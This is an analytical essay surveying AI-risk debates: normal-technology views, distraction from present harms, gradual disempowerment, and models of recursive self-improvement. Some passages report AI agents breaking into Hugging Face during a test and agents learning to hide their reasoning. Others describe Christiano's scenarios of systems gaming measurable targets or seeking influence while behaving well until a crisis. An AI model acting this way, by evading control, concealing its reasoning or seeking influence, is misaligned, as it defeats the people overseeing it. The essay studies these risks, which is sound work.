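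Organisations also have to change before they benefit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs, and nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first power station before electricity showed up in productivity figures. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures fit slow adoption, but they date from only two years after such products reached the mass market and are limited evidence about 2026.

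People who put present-day systems first trust ordinary institutions because these have made dangerous industries safer before. Companies in industries such as mining, meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation often competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered the harm. This stopped once regulation held the companies responsible through inspections, liability or the threat of losing a licence. With self-driving cars, the market and regulators have both favoured safety. Waymo, the company with the most cautious reputation, had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

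These histories are less reassuring about speed. By the paper's own dates, the race in mining ran through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many miners worked and died before the problem was fixed. The paper also leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics, yet rivalry between armies is one of the main reasons to fear that nobody will slow down.

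For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, a society's ability to withstand a failure and recover from it, over measures to contain a superintelligence. One reason is uncertainty about which view of AI is right. The paper argues that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the most likely dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. Another reason is that spreading control among many systems and companies limits the damage one error can do. In the paper's hypothetical example, a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device, so one error destroys data everywhere.

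They are also more hopeful about control than people who fear superintelligence. They doubt that AI acting alone will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. For example, they predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They acknowledge that control becomes harder if the prediction about persuasion is wrong. They would use existing engineering methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires and having it shut down automatically when it passes a safety limit.

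The theory of slow adoption has a gap where the fear of an explosion is greatest, in AI companies' use of their own models for research. These companies don't have to wait for hospitals, regulators or redesigned factories. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so even very fast progress inside a laboratory matters little until others adopt the results. They also expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. But their reply about deployment fails if a system can do serious damage before anyone deploys it.

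### After the agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test inside OpenAI. No customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as a crisis of alignment that will worsen as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while computer-security specialists mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security specialists about the immediate cause, since known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security practice to AI, and say that controlling agents "is not a solved problem".

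They call for investment in better methods of control, in tools that make existing methods usable, and in changes within companies so that people use those tools. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies govern themselves, to pace the most advanced development. They are cautiously optimistic that, with these measures, control can keep up with capabilities.

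This is a noticeable change of emphasis. In 2025 they held that keeping control of AI would require neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They expected market forces to provide most of that control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. In 2026 one of the richest companies in the field had a strong commercial reason to control its agents, but still failed to use methods that already existed. The authors keep their main thesis but say that new evidence has changed their views on AI safety.

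The incidents support the broader case because they are a clear example of a known remedy going unused, which people who put present-day systems first have complained about for years. They also complicate it, because they show that loss of control, long the more speculative of the two concerns, already happens on a small scale. Anyone who wants policy to follow observed harm now has to include loss of control.

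### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The reasoning, according to Richards and colleagues, is that making extinction a global priority displaces some other priority, because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention.

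Others add that the distraction suits AI companies. Loi and colleagues argue that a company can fund research on superintelligence and look responsible without threatening its profits, whereas rules on discrimination or energy use would cost it money now. El Louadi thinks the large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape competition and privacy law. Swoboda and colleagues find this motive implausible because tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and a company that frightens voters about its own technology invites regulation. Brauner and Chan, who helped gather signatures for the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, add that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

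*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the effect on public opinion. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five short news items about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the items differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

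Items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second of these increases was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

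One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not find one. The impact ratings are also puzzling, because participants rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones. Perhaps many did not really picture extinction when they answered.

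These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or fraud. They can't show what happens after years of coverage, because participants saw only five items in a survey. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

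Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Neither figure shows whether one cause took money from the other, because a donor who gives to alignment research might otherwise have given to medicine or to nothing. Swoboda and colleagues cite Grunewald's finding that organisations concerned with AI ethics continued to receive funding after interest in extinction risk rose in 2023. This suggests that there was no sudden loss of funding, but it doesn't show how much these organisations would have received otherwise.

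Lawmaking, at least up to 2024, also gives the charge little support. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues use both examples to argue that politicians continued to address present harms. One member of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but anyone can check the public record. Loi and colleagues point to less visible influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the movement had access, but not that any measure against present harms failed because of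 it.

There is less evidence on newspaper space. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines to support the view that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. Such stories may have replaced articles about biased software or appeared alongside them, and it is hard to determine which from a study of what newspapers printed. All of this evidence also predates the agent incidents, which brought warnings about loss of control to a much wider public, so a distraction too small to detect in 2024 could be larger now.

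The two causes do conflict over particular rules. Limits on the free release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but Richards and colleagues warn that they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. Other measures serve both causes. Brauner and Chan trace both sorts of harm to developers' inability to reliably make AI behave as intended and to competition that rewards haste, and they propose independent audits of AI companies. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and an auditor with access to a company's most advanced systems could also look for signs that those systems are escaping control.

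## The case that slow change can be just as hard to undo

An intelligence explosion is frightening because it might leave no time to repair a mistake. Some researchers think people could have decades and still fail to repair one, because by the time they wanted to reverse a change, they would depend on it too heavily to do so. On this view, a catastrophe could happen without an intelligence explosion, and some of the harms of present-day systems may be its early stages.

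### Danger without an explosion

The machine-learning researcher Victoria Krakovna complained in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that sceptics dismissed AI safety because an explosion sounded like science fiction. She considered an explosion fairly likely, but expected general AI, which can do most tasks humans can, to threaten humanity's existence even if an explosion was impossible.

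Her reasons, like Häggström's, concern what a capable system might do, no matter how slowly people built it. For example, it might follow its instructions in a way nobody wanted, as even simple programs do. In one experiment, researchers used a program that mimics evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, the program produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers.

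Krakovna also doubted that slower progress would keep humans in control. Governments and universities react slowly, and she thought they might not keep up even if AI took months or years to reach or pass human level. That is still fast, roughly the pace of Bostrom's moderate takeoff, and the danger she describes still comes from a powerful machine that escapes its makers' control.

Christiano expects people to encounter many intermediate systems before any that could take over, but he still fears a slower kind of failure. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn in the same way whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

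As AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, he expects the targets to drift away from what people care about. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. At first people would notice such abuses and choose better targets. Eventually the system would become too complicated to fix without more AI, which would have measurable targets of its own. People would be getting richer for a while, so even well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

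Christiano's other scenario ends suddenly. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as this brings them more of it. Society comes to rely on them, and then a war or a cyberattack sets off failures in many systems at once, from which people can't recover. He points out that if people catch every small failure early, they may never see one alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

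Christiano offers these as stories and says that any precise version is very unlikely. The first rests on the familiar problem of organisations distorting their work to meet targets. The second depends on training producing systems that seek influence, and he says he doesn't know how often this would happen.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Slow change could lead to catastrophe even if no AI system had harmful aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state while every AI system did what its owner asked.

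Their argument begins with why institutions serve people now. People deliberately pressure institutions by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so a government or company that neglects people too badly eventually runs into trouble. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than the deliberate pressure, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

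In the US economy, for example, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Most people have money because somebody needs their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all mental work, workers may have no other tasks to move to. A company that has people check every decision would then lose business to one that doesn't. Students would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, so human skill would decline even before AI had fully replaced it. Chan and colleagues fear the same loss of expertise inside AI companies.

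As wages shrank, people would have less influence over what the economy produced. Officials and voters could try to protect them, but companies that profited from AI could spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Each manager who replaced a team and each customer who preferred the cheaper service would have made a sensible choice, and nobody would have decided that people should lose control.

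Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable and perhaps grow richer but no longer decide much. In their extreme outcome, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

The slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor offers little reassurance here, because the process could still happen over decades. Their better reply is that they doubt AI acting alone will be much more capable than people using AI. If they are right, employers and governments will continue to need people.

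### A state that no longer lives on wages

If a country raises 80% of its public revenue from people's wages and spending, and 20% from company profits, its treasury loses money when people lose their jobs. Ministers of every party therefore have a selfish reason to want citizens healthy, educated and at work. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers pushed many states to build schools and extend political rights.

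Suppose that over thirty years AI takes over most of the work, until 80% of government revenue comes from the profits of companies that run it. A lost job now costs the treasury little, a new university is mostly an expense, and a general strike stops only the small part of the economy that still needs workers. But if the largest AI company threatens to move abroad, it endangers much of the budget. The country still holds elections under the same constitution, but its government has less to lose by neglecting voters.

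Voters may see this coming and demand a share of the profits, and the government may agree to pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then rely for their living on the goodwill of a government that no longer depended on their work and so had less reason to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state.

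The last check on a bad government is that its soldiers and police may refuse to obey. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken that check too, because the government would need fewer people to enforce its orders.

The nearest real examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil money. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that such states can ignore their citizens because they tax them little and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes wages. Oil states, however, need human officials and soldiers, so a heavily automated state could have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

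Pensioners are a more hopeful example. Democratic governments treat them with care because they vote, so voting evidently gives people some power even when they do little paid work. Still, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows how well votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone was needed for work.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse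 gas seems minor.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made it nearly impossible for people to argue from shared facts. Criminals break into homes and infrastructure through connected household devices, surveillance makes people afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society is still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents.

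The earlier harms make this attack far worse than it would be in a healthier society, which might have repaired the power grids and carried on. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to work together to restore order. Governments are too busy with emergencies at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

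Many of these harms are usually counted as present-day concerns, which Hinton and others treat as separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because some social harms, though not all, could together lead to an existential catastrophe even if each looks bearable on its own.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but most societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She leaves testing her account with computer simulations to future work. Until someone does this, her account describes a possible route to collapse but doesn't show how likely it is.

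### Easy to change early, hard to change late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes much the same point about fossil fuels and combustion engines, whose effect on the climate became clear only after societies had come to rely on them.

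A benefits office that starts using AI to assess claims could face the same problem. In the first year it still employs its caseworkers, so it could drop the system within days, but it has little evidence of any fault. Ten years later, researchers find that the system has been rejecting valid claims. By then the caseworkers have left, nobody has trained replacements, and the office handles far more claims than people could read. It can ask the supplier to correct the system or buy another one, but it can't easily return to having people assess claims.

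Software is easier to change than roads or power stations, and a supplier might send out a corrected version overnight. That helps if the fault is in the software, but not much if the office has lost the staff who could tell whether the correction worked.

The dilemma also makes change difficult but not impossible. Countries phased out leaded petrol and most of the gases that damage the ozone layer long after whole industries had come to depend on them. Engineers could develop substitutes that did the same job, but a society that wanted to take work back from AI would need people who still knew how to do it. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse, because nobody can predict every harm.

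### Elections, courts and rivals

Slow change ought to be easier to stop. Over twenty years, a country that votes every four years would hold about five national elections. Courts could hear cases, journalists could investigate, and rival companies and states could resist anyone gaining too much power.

Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for imagining societies that slide into disaster with little opposition. He says their accounts include plenty of feedback that worsens the danger and none that restrains it. English textile workers resisted mechanisation by smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. American film and television writers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička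 also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, so the same loss of control is unlikely to happen everywhere.

His examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. By his own account, the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He accepts that a government may emerge stronger from putting down a revolt, and that the gradual scenarios could last a long time before any unrest broke out.

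People who fear slow change argue that each of these safeguards could fail. Voters may not agree that anything is wrong while incomes are rising, and Christiano expects popular movements for reform to be poorly directed. Courts can punish companies only for breaking the law, and most steps towards dependence would be legal. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make the law so complicated that people would need AI to use it.

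Rivals can stop one company or country from seizing power, but competition also makes slow change hard to undo. Christiano notes that a state that held back on AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to avoid such rules as the rules cost them more money.

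The answer about voters is the weakest. Voters can notice that they have lost their jobs without agreeing on a theory of AI, and mass unemployment would probably dominate any election. The argument about competition is more convincing, because a country can want to slow down and still fear what its rivals will do.

People have the most power to change course while employers and governments still need them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI workers. Humans could no longer reverse the change, he said, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them to. A reader of his 2019 post pointed out that such a world would also have automated armies, so people who had lost control gradually could not take it back by force.

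People can rely on AI without losing control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. People who hand work to AI may keep the right to overrule it, an alternative to it, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues explain well how influence could weaken, but they are less convincing that it could never return, because that claim depends on machines replacing people even in the police and the army.

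### Speed and dependence

A mistake can become impossible to correct in two ways. In an intelligence explosion, people may not have time to notice and understand it. People who depend on an AI system may also understand its mistake but be unable to stop using the system. Slowing AI progress would help with the first problem but do little about the second if companies and governments kept handing over work at the same rate.

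Reducing one of these dangers may even increase the other. Christiano expects that in a fast enough takeoff, AI would be less widely used before things went wrong, and the failure would happen inside an AI laboratory. A slower takeoff gives people more time to study AI, but also more time to become dependent on it.

If slow change can be as hard to undo as sudden change, people who worry mainly about present-day systems have a reason to consider how reversible a harm is as well as how many people it hurts. However badly a biased program harms the people it misjudges, it does limited damage to society's ability to correct itself while the office using it can still switch it off, and it becomes more dangerous once the office can't work without it.

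This argument also gives people who fear an intelligence explosion a reason to care about ordinary decisions in offices, hospitals and ministries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems acting together. It places much of the remedy outside AI development, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. An organisation could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. But it would have to pay them every year, and a competitor that dismissed its own trained staff would have lower costs until something went wrong.

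## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough

An intelligence explosion requires the gains from automated research to compound. People disagree about whether each improvement helps enough with the next to make up for improvements getting harder to find. Even if AI never sped up its own development, slow change could still do lasting harm.

### A model of compounding growth

Researchers often describe this loop with a single equation, in which A stands for the capability of AI systems:

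dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. On the right, the constant k sets the general pace, and r determines how strongly that speed depends on A, the capability AI already has. If r is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

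Small differences in r have large effects. The table shows ten doublings of capability, about a thousandfold increase, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With an r of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. A real system would hit some limit long before then, but the equation could still describe much of its growth. Human population growth is a precedent. Ord notes the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the past million years, the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to an r of 2. Had that continued, the population would eventually have become infinite.

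### Where r comes from

The value of r depends on how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology improves at a speed of

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It would be 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubled the rate of progress, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

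With a fixed number of human researchers, r would be 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth would slow down. Jones attributed steady growth in technology to a steadily growing number of researchers.

AI could change this because better software can itself supply more research labour. Suppose A measures efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Total research labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA gives

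dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, like k in the first equation. So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. Because some of that work is duplicated, progress is only 1.52 times as fast, and because new ideas are also harder to find, the growth rate ends up at 1.15 times what it was. The next doubling is therefore quicker. If instead λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.8. Twice as much research then makes progress only 1.32 times as fast, and the difficulty of finding new ideas cuts the growth rate to 0.87 times what it was. The next doubling is slower, even though AI still does all the research.

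The derivation assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers. It covers only efficiency gains, which let the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher but don't make them smarter. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Improvement comes in generations

The equation treats progress as continuous, but much of it comes in steps. Developers train a model, it helps them build a second, and only then can the second help build a third. In August 2026, Ord showed that these steps make a true singularity much harder to reach.

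If every generation takes the same amount of time, capability can't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. For example, if each generation adds the square of its own capability, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over the next four generations.

Unlimited growth in finite time therefore requires generation time to shrink towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so it finishes the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year. The total time approaches four years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings would fit.

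Generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and the singularity would never arrive. If generation time falls quickly enough, even small improvements produce a singularity, as long as the improvements don't shrink so fast that capability levels off.

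Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to come close to zero. Developing a new way to print computer chips can take decades, and designing better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, can take months. An AI system might redesign its scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools, in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

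He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Growth would speed up while automation shortened each generation, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations could get no shorter. Eventually capability would level off near some ceiling.

Ord's correction is a good argument against expecting a literal singularity, but it offers only limited reassurance, because most people who fear an intelligence explosion would fear it even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, the world would still get ten years of progress every year.

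### What past software progress suggests

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers. They begin with a toy example in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two of these researchers.

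Ideas get harder to find as research advances. If the first doubling takes two papers, the second six and the third 18, they take two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second takes three papers and the third four and a half, the times are two months, one and a half months and just over one month. Progress accelerates in this case because the workforce doubles each time while the work required grows by only half.

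Forethought measures this balance with the return to research, which is the number of times software capability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Growth accelerates if the return is above 1. In Jones's model, the return is λ divided by β, so it is 1.5 in the first worked case above and about 0.67 in the second.

Before AI takes over research, people can estimate the return by comparing past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. Forethought relies mainly on work by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Forethought put the return for AI software at roughly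 1 to 4.

This is a reason to take an explosion seriously, but the estimate is rough. The number of researchers in a field is a poor guide to how good they are or how hard they work. Their computing power also grew over the same years, so some of the progress that Forethought credits to people may be due to better hardware.

### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automated researchers would also need it to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A million automated researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

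Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If software became efficient enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could catch design errors before running a test and stop the test as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolds.

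Even so, Forethought lowers its estimated return to between 0.5 and 2 when computing power is fixed. Progress would fizzle out at the low end of this range and explode at the high end, so the outcome could depend on how well these workarounds perform.

Many software improvements help mainly when developers also use more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on scale. If that pattern continues, better algorithms may improve AI much less on a fixed stock of computers than the historical record suggests.

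But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were buying more computers every year. If the number of computers were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, and the historical data can't rule it out. The supply of computers could also grow during an intelligence explosion, because companies could spend the money they earn from better AI on more computers, though that feedback loop is slower than one based on software alone.

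### Long training runs

The most powerful models can take months to train, so even a brilliant automated researcher might wait months for a better successor. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. In its example, a 30-fold gain lets developers train a new model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. Repeated often enough, such savings could bring training time close to zero.

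Training runs could also reach a minimum length. Ord expects each kind of improvement to take some time that developers can't eliminate, and Forethought concedes that the faster methods may fail. A two-week minimum, for example, would rule out a singularity but still allow about 26 generations a year. Long training runs are therefore a better argument against infinite growth than against dangerously fast growth.

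### Work that resists automation

If AI could do 90% of a research project instantly, but the remaining 10% still took people as long as before, the whole project would be only ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to decisions that AI can't make because it can't predict what people want.

In Liang's model, people have to specify what they want, check the results and correct errors. Better AI reduces this effort, but the effort remains proportional to the size of the task. In one simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, a much more accurate AI system cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but a task twice as long still took people about twice as much effort.

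Errors also build up over long tasks. An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. People therefore have to check the work at intervals unless the system becomes much more reliable or can find its own mistakes.

Liang doesn't claim to prove that AI research must work this way. The model assumes that the AI system can't predict some decisions and doesn't learn during a task. Continued progress might remove these limits. If they disappeared completely, human effort in the model would suddenly fall to a small fixed amount, however large the task. Modest gains today would then be poor evidence that later gains must also be modest, though Liang considers this sudden change the prediction most likely to be wrong.

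Partial automation could also cause a burst of progress that soon stops. Suppose a training process has two equally expensive parts, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that part free, the whole process would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts growth spurts and think AI is very likely to help with some parts of model training more than others. AI might also become excellent at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code faster, and remain much weaker at choosing what to study.

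### Thorstad's philosophical critique

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the hypothesis assume growth so fast and sustained that they need strong evidence for it, which they haven't given. He doubts such growth because ideas get harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

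Thorstad is right that Good's argument proves less than Good thought. Even if a machine can design better machines, each new design might take much more effort than the last, and then there would be no explosion. Forethought's model already includes these diminishing returns. They stop an acceleration only if they outweigh the growth in AI labour, so the outcome depends on the relative size of the two effects.

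The argument from linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Ord points out that a rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's critique is strongest against people who treat an explosion as the natural result of human-level AI, and weaker against those who only say it is possible.

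### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop was at the time. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

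According to their calculation, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on this index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual effect was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later company survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

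Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining doesn't depend on it. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point has probably been rising, so the latest point may have helped much more than the first. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

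Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine. One is efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it has already automated. The other is capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. Combining them would imply that enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

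In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets faster at the same tasks, but the tasks people still do limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same limited computing power has to cover all of them. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on the slower of the two.

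Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency, which has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with the growth of research labour at leading companies, which has risen by about 2.4. This gives an estimated return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true return could easily be above or below 1.

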